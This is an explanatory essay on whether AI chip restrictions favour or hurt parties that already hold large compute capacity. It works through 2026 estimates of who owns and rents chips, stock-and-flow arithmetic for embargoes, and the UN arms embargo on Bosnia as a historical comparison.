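# Whether compute restrictions disadvantage actors that already hold large installed capacity

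## What is a compute restriction, and who already holds the compute?

A compute restriction is a rule that limits who may buy, hold or use the specialised chips that run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the processing capacity those chips supply. It appeals to regulators as a target because chips, unlike ideas or software, are physical objects with a maker, a price and a location. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and several writers on AI risk want much wider limits that would bind every country.

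Whenever a compute restriction takes effect, some states and companies already own a great deal of compute and others are still trying to get it. People dispute whether the restriction protects those that already have compute or harms them more than it harms latecomers, and they often disagree about what they are counting.

### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that engineers first made for drawing images. Google designs its own line, the TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and Huawei's Ascend is the main Chinese make. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still outruns supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). (Epoch, a research organisation, compiles most of the public figures on this subject,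 so its name will come up a lot.)

One chip is far too slow to produce a leading AI model, so operators link thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single machine (Amazon, *10 AI chip terms to know*). They house the cluster in a data centre that supplies power, cooling and fast connections. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified Colossus, a site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most powerful AI system in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it drew as much power as 250,000 households.

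These machines are used to train models and to run them. During training, a model learns from data, and a large training run occupies a whole cluster for weeks or months. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. A company that gets no new chips can keep running the models it has already trained, and a government can restrict training without restricting inference.

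### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is nearly useless. Analysts usually convert counts into multiples of one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. (8-bit arithmetic uses short, imprecise numbers, which work well enough for AI.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or H100e.

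The unit's main weakness is that it leaves out memory. To produce each word, a language model has to read a huge set of stored numbers from the chip's memory, and the arithmetic circuits often sit idle until the numbers arrive. Nvidia's H200, for example, is the H100's processor with more and faster memory but no extra arithmetic speed, so it counts as exactly 1 H100e. Yet Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, puts its output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on one of Meta's Llama models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the unit leaves out software as well as memory, but uses it anyway for lack of a better one.

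Epoch published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model is working as an agent on a long task with a lot of text already in memory. Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the H200's capacity on this index but a much smaller lead in raw 8-bit speed, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The index models what hardware could do in principle, and when Epoch checked it against a real system, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

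H100e is good enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons of compute, but it is unreliable for claims that one party has 20% more than another, particularly if their chips come from different generations and are used for inference.

### Three kinds of rule

A supply restriction stops or slows the acquisition of new equipment but leaves existing equipment in place. The leading real example is the American limits on chip exports to China, which began in 2022 and were tightened in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Such export controls target one buyer. A halt to chip production or a moratorium on building data centres would also be a supply restriction, but it would apply to everyone.

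A holdings limit caps how much compute a party may possess, or requires it to give some up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a severe one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under which nobody could keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside international monitoring.

A use limit restricts what people may do with computing hardware but does not restrict owning it. Yudkowsky called for such a limit in a 2023 essay in *Time*, proposing a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, to be lowered over the years.

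An incumbent is a state or firm that already has large installed capacity when a rule begins, and a newcomer is one that has little and is trying to build up. Installed capacity means equipment that the party has and can switch on, not equipment it has ordered or hopes to build. The labels are relative, so Chinese companies are newcomers compared with Google but incumbents compared with companies almost anywhere outside the United States.

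### Who has the compute in late 2026

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch was able to use customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

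The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter citing Epoch's figures second-hand, reports that the United States took 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number. That is nearly double China's share of the computing power, because so many of its chips are slower models. H100e understates inference performance most for the newest chips, and the United States has received most of the recent deliveries, so its share of the world's capacity to run models is probably higher than 72%.

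Ownership is concentrated among firms as well. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American firms.

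April's 5% and October's 10% measure different things, so they don't show that China's share doubled in six months. The April figure covers what Chinese companies owned through the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips. The October figure covers where chips have physically gone, through the middle of 2026.

Most of this stock is new. If raw compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, more than 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in those twelve months. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that growth since 2022 has been faster still, at about 3.3-fold a year. Incumbency in this field is therefore recent, and a party that stopped buying would soon lose share if the others continued.

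### Owning, hosting and renting

"Holding" compute can mean owning the chips, having them on one's territory, or renting time on them, usually over the internet from a cloud company. Different parties often own, host and use the same chips, whereas a single country nearly always does all three with a battleship.

OpenAI set off the AI boom with ChatGPT but owns very little of the hardware it depends on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was renting about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. By then chip makers had sold around 20 million H100e, of which perhaps 16 million were running, since installation takes months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also rents most of its compute, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the entire Colossus 1 site, about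 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories share them with cloud customers, advertising systems and other uses. According to the Epoch paper, Meta's laboratory probably had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether Google's had more or less.

The distribution differs again when compute is counted by the country that hosts it. In a dataset by Pilz and colleagues, which covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China 15%. Three of the 60 largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). But a machine's location is weak evidence of who uses it. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has had access to 36,000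 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by NDTV. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and screening against sanctions lists, according to Epoch AI.

Each of these connections gives a government a different way to influence compute. A state can give orders to a company headquartered on its territory or to the operator of a building there, and these are often different companies. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) give the example of Switzerland, whose companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, though only one of those activities takes place on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with four positions on its territory and one held by its own firms. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection amounts to control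 by itself.

Whom a restriction affects depends on whether it targets owning compute or using it. An export ban blocks would-be owners but can leave renters unaffected, as ByteDance's arrangement shows. A cap on holdings would first affect Google, Microsoft and the other companies that rent out compute, and would affect OpenAI only through lost contracts. A ceiling on training runs restricts whoever is doing the training, while a cloud company with no large model of its own might see only a drop in orders. The claim that a restriction would hurt "the incumbents" could therefore refer to either owners or users.

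### Two meanings of "disadvantage"

Suppose a rule has been in force for some years. The incumbent now has A₁ compute, where it would have had A₀ without the rule, and the newcomer has B₁ instead of B₀. The incumbent is worse off in absolute terms if A₁ is smaller than A₀, and worse off relative to the newcomer if A₁/B₁ is smaller than A₀/B₀. Both tests compare the outcome with what would have happened without the rule, not with the situation before it began, so a country whose stock of chips keeps growing under an embargo may still have lost a great deal.

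The two tests can give opposite answers. Take an incumbent with 100 units, a newcomer with 10, and a halt on all new chips:

- Without the halt, the incumbent grows to 300 and the newcomer to 60, a lead of 5 to 1.
- With the halt, they stay at 100 and 10, a lead of 10 to 1.

The incumbent has given up 200 units and the newcomer 50, so the incumbent can correctly complain that it gave up four times as much. But the halt also doubled the incumbent's lead, as the newcomer can point out.

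Rivals can also be compared by the absolute gap between them, which shrinks from 240 units to 90 in this example. Which measure matters depends on what the compute is for. If the two are competing for the same customers or running the same kind of research, their shares are a reasonable guide. But some tasks need a fixed minimum. If training a certain model takes 50 units, the halt prevents the newcomer from training it but not the incumbent. If it takes 250, the halt stops only the incumbent, because the newcomer could not have trained the model anyway.

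## When does cutting off new supplies help the side that already has more?

The halt on new chips in the last example doubled the incumbent's lead because the newcomer had been growing faster than the incumbent. If the newcomer had been growing more slowly, the same halt would have reduced the incumbent's lead. Simple arithmetic shows which result to expect, and it applies to rifles as well as chips.

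### The stock equation

A party's stock next year is whatever survives of this year's stock plus whatever it acquires:

next year's stock = (1 − loss rate) × this year's stock + new acquisitions

The loss rate is the share of its units that a party uses up, breaks or wears out in a year. A party that starts the year with 100 units, loses 10% of them and gets 20 new ones will end the year with 90 + 20 = 110.

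Now take an incumbent with stock A and a newcomer with stock B. They acquire a and b units a year, and both have the same loss rate, d. Next year the ratio of their stocks will be

((1 − d)A + a) / ((1 − d)B + b)

Next year's ratio of stocks is a weighted average of A/B, the ratio of the old stocks, and a/b, the ratio of the acquisitions. The weight on a/b is the share of the newcomer's stock next year that will be new. So the ratio of stocks moves towards the ratio of acquisitions each year, and it moves fast when most of the newcomer's equipment is recent.

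A cutoff on both sides reduces new supplies, a and b, to zero. Both stocks then shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio of the incumbent's stock to the newcomer's stays at A/B. The incumbent therefore gains relative to the newcomer only if a/b would have been smaller than A/B, meaning that the newcomer was catching up. If the incumbent was pulling away, it loses the extra lead it would have built.

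Suppose the stocks are 100 and 20, a ratio of 5:1, and nothing wears out.

- If each side acquires 20 units, they have 120 and 40 a year later and the ratio is 3:1. A cutoff would have kept it at 5:1, so it helps the incumbent.
- If the incumbent acquires 50 and the newcomer 5, they have 150 and 25 and the ratio is 6:1. A cutoff would have kept it at 5:1, so it hurts the incumbent.

"Catching up" here means growing faster in percentage terms. If a newcomer adds 10 units to its 20 while the incumbent adds 40 to its 100, the newcomer is catching up because the incumbent's lead falls from 5:1 to about 4.7:1, even though the gap widens from 80 units to 110.

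Whether a cutoff helps the side that already has more depends on what each side would have acquired during it, which nobody can observe. A newcomer that buys little today may have a large order pending or a factory half built. Two people can therefore agree on every figure for existing stocks and still disagree about whom a cutoff favours, because they expect different purchases. Existing stocks are a particularly poor guide when growth is fast, as it is for AI compute, most of which was less than a year old in mid-2026.

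### When one side's equipment wears out faster

Assuming equal loss rates is convenient but often wrong, because one side may fight or compute more intensively, own complicated machines that need foreign parts, or rely on ammunition, which it can use only once.

Suppose the incumbent starts with 100 units and loses 40% of its stock each year, while the newcomer starts with 20 and loses 10%. After three years of a complete cutoff, the incumbent has 21.6 units and the newcomer has 14.6. The ratio has fallen from 5:1 to about 1.5:1, and a year later the newcomer is very slightly ahead. A lead that depends on steady deliveries is fragile, as the better-equipped armies found when shells ran short in the Arab–Israeli war of 1948.

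When the two sides' losses are unequal, the effect of a cutoff depends on how the ratio of the supplies they would have acquired compares with the ratio of their surviving old stocks. After one year, 60 of the incumbent's units and 18 of the newcomer's survive, a ratio of 3.3:1. Over that year, the cutoff reduces the incumbent's relative lead only if the incumbent would have acquired more than 3.3 times as much as the newcomer. The fall to 1.5:1 alone therefore doesn't show that the cutoff hurt the incumbent.

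Whether a cutoff helps the incumbent depends on how many new units each side would otherwise have received. Suppose the incumbent has 100 units and needs 40 new ones a year to keep its stock steady, while the newcomer has 20 and needs 2. If each had been getting the amount it needed, the incumbent would have kept its 5:1 lead indefinitely, and the cutoff reduces that lead to 1.5:1 by the third year. But if each had been getting 20 a year, the newcomer would have overtaken the incumbent by the third year, with 69 units to 61, so the cutoff helps the incumbent by leaving it with a 1.5:1 lead.

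Both cases assume that the cutoff doesn't change the loss rates, but in practice an embargo on weapons or machines often covers spare parts and servicing too. Suppose that without a cutoff, both sides lose 10% of their stock and acquire 20 units each year. After three years they would have 127 and 69 units, a ratio of about 1.8:1. If a cutoff raises the incumbent's loss rate to 40% because its machines need foreign parts, while the newcomer's stays at 10%, the ratio after three years is 1.5:1. The incumbent's lead is smaller than it would have been without the cutoff, even though the newcomer was catching up, which reverses the basic rule. Resupply dependence, the need for outside help to keep existing equipment working, can matter more than the size of the stock.

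### Leaks, one-sided cutoffs and caps

Real cutoffs are rarely complete and rarely apply equally to both sides. The table uses the simplest case again, in which one side starts with 100 units and the other with 20, neither loses any, and each adds 20 a year unless a rule prevents it.

| Rule | Incumbent after three years | Newcomer after three years | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 160 | 80 | 2:1 |
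| Complete cutoff on both | 100 | 20 | 5:1 |
| Cutoff on both, but 10 a year leak to the newcomer | 100 | 50 | 2:1 |
| Cutoff on both, but 10 a year leak to the incumbent | 130 | 20 | 6.5:1 |
| Cutoff on the newcomer only | 160 | 20 | 8:1 |
| Cutoff on the incumbent only | 100 | 80 | 1.25:1 |
| Holdings limit of 40 | 40 | 40 | 1:1 |

If half the newcomer's normal supply leaks through, the incumbent's benefit is gone by the third year. If the leak continues for five years, the incumbent's lead is 1.4:1, smaller than the 1.7:1 it would have had with no rule. The outcome can therefore depend on which side is better at smuggling or has friendlier neighbours.

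Some evidence suggests that arms embargoes leak through neighbouring countries. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, found that arms imports systematically rise in the countries around a conflict state under embargo, which they consider consistent with exporters redirecting their trade. The evidence is indirect, since weapons delivered to a neighbour may stay there. The balance between two sides in a war also depends on which of them controls the border crossings.

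When a supplier cuts off only one side, there is no need to compare the ratio of the two sides' stocks with the ratio of their new acquisitions. The target loses ground to a rival that keeps buying, however much the target holds, and its stock only determines how long it can carry on. But a cutoff aimed at one country can apply equally to the firms inside it. An export ban on China could make a large Chinese company fall behind its American competitors while protecting it from a Chinese start-up that can't buy chips either.

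Some export controls restrict quality instead of quantity. In *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues model such controls by letting importers buy weapons with only a fraction of the quality that the producing country supplies to its own forces. In their model, a weapon of half the quality provides half the service. If a rule halves the quality of what the newcomer can buy and doesn't affect the incumbent, the newcomer's 20 units a year count as 10, and the ratio after three years is 3.2:1.

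A limit on holdings, by contrast, can erase the incumbent's lead. If the incumbent has 100 units and the newcomer has 20, a limit of 40 forces the incumbent to give up 60 and the newcomer none, so the ratio drops immediately from 5:1 to 2:1. A year later the newcomer has reached the limit too, and they are level. An incumbent that expected to stay ahead would not welcome this, but one that expected the newcomer to overtake it might prefer guaranteed parity. If each side instead had to surrender half its stock, they would have 50 and 10, and the ratio would still be 5:1.

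### When the ratio is the wrong measure

Economists who model arms races often assume that security depends on relative stocks, as Levine and Smith (1997) do in *The arms trade and the stability of regional arms races*. That is reasonable when each side's equipment mainly serves to counter the other's, but other assumptions can change the conclusion about whether a cutoff helps the side that already has more.

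Dunne and colleagues discuss two standard formulas for the probability of winning a conflict. If both sides use their equipment equally well, the incumbent's chance is either

p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

or

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

The first formula calculates the incumbent's chance of winning from the ratio of the two sides' stocks, and the second uses the difference between them. The parameters m and k set how decisive an advantage in equipment is. With m = 1 and k = 0.02, an incumbent with 100 units against a rival's 20 has about an 83% chance of winning under either formula. If a cutoff lasts until wear has halved both stocks, to 50 and 10, which takes between six and seven years at an annual loss rate of 10%, the incumbent's chance is still 83% under the first formula. Under the second, it falls to 69% because the gap has shrunk from 80 units to 40. A cutoff can therefore hurt an incumbent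 whose advantage depends on the gap, even if the ratio stays the same.

Wear also changes the outcome for tasks that need a fixed minimum of compute. Suppose a project takes 60 units, the incumbent starts with 100 and the newcomer with 20, both lose 10% a year, and each would normally acquire 20 a year. Without a cutoff, the incumbent can do the project throughout and the newcomer can do it from the third year. A cutoff keeps the ratio between them at 5:1, but the newcomer never reaches 60 units, and the incumbent falls from 66 units after four years to 59 after five. The incumbent therefore gets about two extra years as the only party able to do the project, after which neither can.

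Thresholds can also apply to ratios. If an attacker needs three times as much equipment as the defender, a cutoff that keeps the attacker's advantage from falling from 5:1 to 2:1 could determine whether an attack is feasible, but one that keeps it from rising from 5:1 to 6:1 makes little difference.

### Buying ahead of a cutoff

The discussion so far has assumed that the cutoff comes as a surprise. A buyer that expects a cutoff has a reason to buy early, because equipment bought this year will still be useful in later years when none is for sale.

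*The Economics of the International Arms Trade* (Levine, Sen and Smith, 1993) models a country's military capability as depending on the stock of arms it has acquired. It distinguishes short-sighted buyers, who respond to current stocks, from forward-looking buyers, for whom it matters a great deal whether they believe the supplier. A supplier that threatens an embargo may later prefer the income from sales, and one that promises to resupply a customer in wartime may change its mind. A buyer who trusts a promise of resupply therefore has less reason to hold reserves, and will suffer more if the supplier breaks it.

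Stockpiling fits several years of purchases into one. In the earlier example, suppose both sides have a year's warning and each buys 60 units in that year instead of 20. They enter the cutoff with 160 and 80, the same as after three years of normal trade, so the cutoff has no effect on either stock until the fourth year. But one side may be better able to buy early. If only the incumbent has the money or the factory contacts to do so, it enters the cutoff with 160 units against 40, a ratio of 4:1. If both sides had bought their usual 20 units in the warning year, the ratio would have been 3:1.

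Stockpiling works best for things that last. Someone who buys two years ahead still has 81% of the purchase when it is needed if 10% is lost each year, but 36% if the annual loss is 40%.

The evidence that buyers stockpile when restrictions are threatened is mixed. Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, compared threatened and imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009 using a gravity model, a standard statistical method that predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the country imposing them and its target, but threatened sanctions increased it. The pattern also held for food and medicinal products. Afesorgbor suggests that traders on both sides may have been stockpiling, which is plausible, but trade figures don't show whether the goods were stored.

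Russia's situation after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 was quite different. In *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) matched Russian customs records with the sanctions lists of nine governments, including the United States and the European Union. About 87% of the sanctions, counted by trade flow (one product from one country), came in the first two months, and traders showed no sign of having anticipated them before the war. The later sanctions were easier to predict because most covered products that another government had already sanctioned. Russian buyers therefore had months when they could have legally stocked up before these later sanctions.

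Instead, imports that would later come under these sanctions fell by an average of 34% before the sanctions took effect, compared with other trade flows and with the period before the war. The comparison accounts for general changes in demand for each product and in trade with each country, so consumer boycotts or a broad collapse in trade with Europe don't explain the drop. Egorov and colleagues found no evidence of stockpiling from the sanctioning countries. They say the mechanism is unclear, but the pattern fits exporters gradually giving up on Russian customers they expected to lose anyway.

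The threat of sanctions also reduced trade in goods that were never sanctioned. By one estimate, the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, or about a month and a half's worth. Two-thirds of that reduction was in trade that was threatened with sanctions but not sanctioned.

In one partial exception, imports of products through countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose months before those products were first sanctioned. So Russian buyers may have wanted to stock up early but found that their usual suppliers wouldn't sell.

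I would not read either result as a general law. Afesorgbor's result covers half a century of disputes, most of them unlike a major war. The Russian study is far more detailed, but it covers one country in extreme circumstances. A buyer can stockpile only if a seller cooperates, and a seller that expects to lose the market may rush to fill orders or leave early.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

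The stock equation treats equipment as a single number and leaves out how well people use it. Dunne and colleagues include a term that multiplies each side's strength by its effectiveness. If the newcomer gets twice as much out of every unit, a 5:1 lead in equipment amounts to only 2.5:1. A constant difference in skill doesn't change whom a cutoff favours on the ratio measure, because it scales every ratio equally. But skill can change, and improving it is one of the few ways left to gain ground under a complete cutoff.

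Substitution is a bigger problem for the model, because a party that can't buy may start to produce. Smith and Levine (2000), in *Arms export controls and proliferation*, argue that export controls can strengthen the incentive to do so. Suppose the newcomer in the no-losses example spends three years of a cutoff building a factory, which then makes 30 units a year. By the fifth year it has 80 units against the incumbent's 100, a ratio of 1.25:1, compared with 1.7:1 under normal trade. The incumbent could also build a factory, and may have more engineers and money for it. Garcia-Alonso and Levine, in *Arms Trade and Arms Races*, conclude that controls on suppliers won't be enough to stop arms spreading to countries that initially produce none.

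A restriction can also raise the price of equipment without stopping sales. *The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) examines a scheme in which supplying countries form a cartel, tax arms exports and distribute the proceeds to the buyers. A tax without such payments would probably cut the poorer side's purchases more, and the poorer side is not necessarily the one with the smaller stock.

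Finally, each side's purchases depend on what the other does. The table's 8:1 ratio for a cutoff on the newcomer alone assumes that the incumbent keeps acquiring 20 units a year. If it was buying only to keep up with the newcomer, it may stop, and the ratio would stay at 5:1. The incumbent may also attack while its advantage lasts. When a restriction binds both rivals, each has less to fear from the other's future purchases and can spend the money on something else. For this reason, Garcia-Alonso and Levine allow that supply controls may leave the importing countries better off, even with fewer or worse weapons.

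## Why did the arms embargo on Yugoslavia favour the side that inherited the arsenal?

During the wars that broke up Yugoslavia in the 1990s, the United Nations banned arms deliveries to the whole country. The ban applied to every side on paper, but Serbs controlled most of the Yugoslav army. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the ban preserved the Bosnian Serbs' lead in equipment, roughly as the stock equation predicts when a poorly armed newcomer has money and willing sellers. The Bosnian Serbs still lost ground in the last months of the war, while the embargo was in force, so their lead was not enough to protect them indefinitely.

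### How the Bosnian Serbs got the weapons

On 25 September 1991, while the Yugoslav army was fighting Croatian forces over Croatia's independence, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 713 (1991)*. It ordered all states to stop delivering weapons and military equipment to Yugoslavia. According to *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (1993), part of a court case that Bosnia later brought, the Yugoslav government had requested the embargo itself. Its army was already well stocked. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) acknowledges that several observers noted at the time that the ban would freeze each party's holdings and so greatly benefit the Serbs, who dominated the army and, to a lesser extent, the arms industry.

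Yugoslavia then broke up, but the embargo stayed in force. In January 1992 the Security Council declared in Resolution 727 that the embargo applied to all the successor states. Bosnia declared independence that March and joined the UN in May, already under an embargo that another government had requested.

As the Yugoslav army withdrew from Croatia under a ceasefire plan, it moved large amounts of heavy weaponry into Bosnia. In May 1992 it officially left Bosnia too, but left behind the units whose members came from there. The UN Secretary-General warned that month that as many as 50,000 mostly Serb troops would remain with their weapons. General Ratko Mladić, who had commanded the Yugoslav army in Bosnia, became commander of the new Bosnian Serb army.

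Bosnia also held a huge stockpile from the Cold War. According to the US National Intelligence Council's *Lifting the Arms Embargo* (1994), Yugoslavia had stored these supplies for a war of attrition against a Soviet invasion, and the Bosnian Serbs inherited most of them. In April 1992 the Bosnian government had to assemble a mostly Bosniac (Bosnian Muslim) army from territorial defence units, police, paramilitaries and criminal gangs. This army had more men than its opponents but few weapons, and most of the men were untrained.

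The Serbs captured most of their territory in the first 60 days of the war, which began on 6 April 1992. The embargo probably explains little of that, because a government a few weeks old could hardly have bought a tank force and learned to use it by June, even without an embargo. The Serbs' inherited weapons gave them an advantage from the first day, and the embargo mattered more over the next three years, when the government would otherwise have had time to catch up.

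### The balance two years into the war

The National Intelligence Council wrote its memorandum in May 1994 to assess what would happen if the Security Council lifted the embargo. It gave these estimates of the forces in Bosnia that March:

| | Bosnian Serb army | Bosnian government | Bosnian Croats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troops | up to 85,000 | 100,000–130,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Tanks | 400–600 | 20–30 | 40–50 |
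| Other armoured vehicles | 200 | under 25 | unknown |
| Artillery, rocket launchers and heavy mortars | 1,000–1,400 | 200–300 | 50–80 |
| Combat aircraft | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Helicopters | 22 | 4–5 | 6 |

The Serbs had between 13 and 30 tanks for each government tank, and three to seven times as many heavy guns and mortars. The government had more soldiers, but they could rarely answer Serb artillery or stop Serb armour, a serious problem for an army defending besieged towns.

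The analysts judged that the embargo had had virtually no effect on Serbia and the Bosnian Serbs, and little on Croatia. It mainly limited the Bosnian government. They expected the Serbs' inventory to last for years at the rate they were using it. That rate was probably low because, according to the United Nations report, the conflict was more often one of attrition, terror and gangsterism than of intense combat. In terms of the stock equation, the incumbent had a large stock and a low loss rate, so a cutoff took a long time to hurt it.

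The memorandum calls the Bosnian Serbs "largely self sufficient" in armaments, which seems too strong. The UN report found that they relied on Serbia and Montenegro, the remaining part of Yugoslavia, for materiel, intelligence and money throughout the war. Serbia had its own arms factories, and Lauterpacht noted that it also imported weapons along the Danube in breach of the embargo. The Bosnian Serbs therefore had a supplier as well as a large stock. How long the stock alone would have lasted is unclear, so the case is limited evidence that a large stock protects its owner.

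The Bosnian government had no such neighbour. Serb and Croat forces surrounded its territory, and the National Intelligence Council said the embargo worked against it because of this isolation. Some weapons had come through Croatia early in the war, but Croatia stopped the deliveries in April 1993, when Bosniacs and Bosnian Croats began fighting each other. The government then relied on old Yugoslav stocks, captured weapons, a little local production and small quantities that Iran and Malaysia smuggled in.

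Without the embargo, the Bosnian government could have bought many more weapons. It had set aside millions of dollars for them, and Turkey had stockpiled light arms for it in Istanbul. Suppose the Serbs had 500 tanks and the government 25, and that without an embargo each side would have acquired another 100. The Serb lead would have dropped from 20:1 to less than 5:1, and the Serbs would have needed 2,000 more tanks to keep it at 20:1. If relative stocks are what matters, the embargo therefore helped the Serbs under almost any plausible assumption about purchases. The absolute gap, however, would have stayed at 475 tanks if Serbia had matched every government purchase, and the analysts did expect Serbia to send more weapons if the government received large shipments.

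### Would lifting the embargo have helped?

The simplest argument for lifting the embargo was that it kept victims of attack from defending themselves. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a former Polish prime minister who investigated human rights in Yugoslavia for the UN, reported in November 1992 that the imbalance in weapons had contributed to the intensity of ethnic cleansing in Serb-controlled areas. The UN General Assembly repeated his statement word for word in a resolution the following month.

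Supporters also thought that arming the government might help end the war. Zalmay Khalilzad, an analyst at the RAND Corporation and a former Pentagon official, argued at a June 1995 briefing that the Serbs wouldn't accept a settlement while they expected to gain more by fighting. He pointed out that the Afghan guerrillas had faced worse odds when the United States started arming them in the 1980s. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *The Military Balance in Bosnia* (1995) summarises the briefing.

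Six members of the Security Council voted on 29 June 1993 to exempt Bosnia from the embargo. Nobody voted against, but the other nine abstained, and a resolution needs nine votes in favour to pass.

The DCI Interagency Balkan Task Force's American intelligence assessment *Likely Consequences of Fully Lifting the Arms Embargo on Bosnia* (March 1993) predicted that more weapons would improve the Bosnian government's defences but wouldn't enable it to retake lost territory without long-term foreign help. The 1994 memorandum reached much the same conclusion.

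The government would need time to turn weapons into fighting units. Its soldiers already knew how to use mortars and antitank missiles, so they could quickly put more of them to use. To retake and hold much territory, they would need large numbers of tanks and heavy guns, several months of training in coordinated attacks, and workshops near the front to repair the equipment. Receiving different models from different donors would make all of this harder.

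Second, Croatia controlled the routes. Serb artillery could easily close the airfields, so most shipments would have to come overland from Croatian ports. The analysts expected Croatia to let light weapons through and take a share of them, but to be reluctant about heavy weapons, which the Bosnian government might turn on the Bosnian Croats. Croatia would probably let those through too under firm American pressure, provided it received similar arms itself.

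Third, the Serbs would probably strike before the new weapons were ready. The analysts predicted that they would attack the government's isolated enclaves and detain UN personnel, and that the UN peacekeeping mission would then collapse. Without peacekeepers, the enclaves would fall quickly. Serbia would give the Bosnian Serbs whatever support they needed to avoid defeat.

These are good reasons to doubt that lifting the embargo in 1994 would have worked quickly, but they don't show that the embargo had been harmless. The training delay, for example, arose partly because the embargo had kept heavy weapons from the government for two years. The embargo didn't forbid training, and Khalilzad said foreign instructors could start at once, in Croatia or even Germany. The government's allies could therefore have shortened the delay by starting training before the first tank arrived.

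The prediction of a Serb attack also depended on what NATO would do. The analysts assumed that lifting the embargo would fundamentally change the no-fly zone and the UN-declared "safe areas" around the enclaves. Norman Cigar, a professor at the US Marine Corps School of Advanced Warfighting who spoke at the same briefing, agreed that there would be a dangerous interval. He thought air power might have to protect the enclaves until the Bosnians could use their new equipment.

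In July 1995, the Serbs captured two of the enclaves, Srebrenica and Žepa, with the embargo still in force. After taking Srebrenica, they murdered thousands of Bosniac men and boys. Keeping the embargo hadn't prevented the attacks its defenders feared, though trying to lift it earlier might have brought them sooner.

### The right to self-defence

In March 1993 Bosnia sued Serbia and Montenegro at the International Court of Justice, accusing it of breaching the Genocide Convention. Bosnia also challenged the embargo, arguing that the Court must read Resolution 713 in a way that didn't impair the right to self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves for every state. It further argued that the resolution must not be read as imposing any embargo on Bosnia, because the Security Council would then have exceeded its legal powers. Both submissions are recorded in the International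 Court of Justice's *Application of Genocide Convention* (1993).

In July 1993, Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice for an interim order stating that it "must have the ability to obtain" weapons from other countries. The Court's *Order of 13 September 1993* (1993) explains that it refused because an interim order can only tell the parties to a case what to do, whereas Bosnia wanted a declaration of its rights to guide the rest of the world, particularly the Security Council. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the embargo violated Bosnia's right to self-defence.

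Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia had appointed as an additional judge for the case, was more sympathetic. He doubted that anyone could interpret the resolution as excluding Bosnia, since the Security Council had repeatedly reaffirmed the embargo after Bosnia became independent. He relied instead on *jus cogens*, the small set of fundamental rules, including the ban on genocide, that neither a treaty nor the Security Council can override. If the embargo was leaving Bosnia unable to resist genocide, he reasoned, the Security Council had unknowingly called on UN members to support genocide to some degree, and the resolution might no longer bind them.

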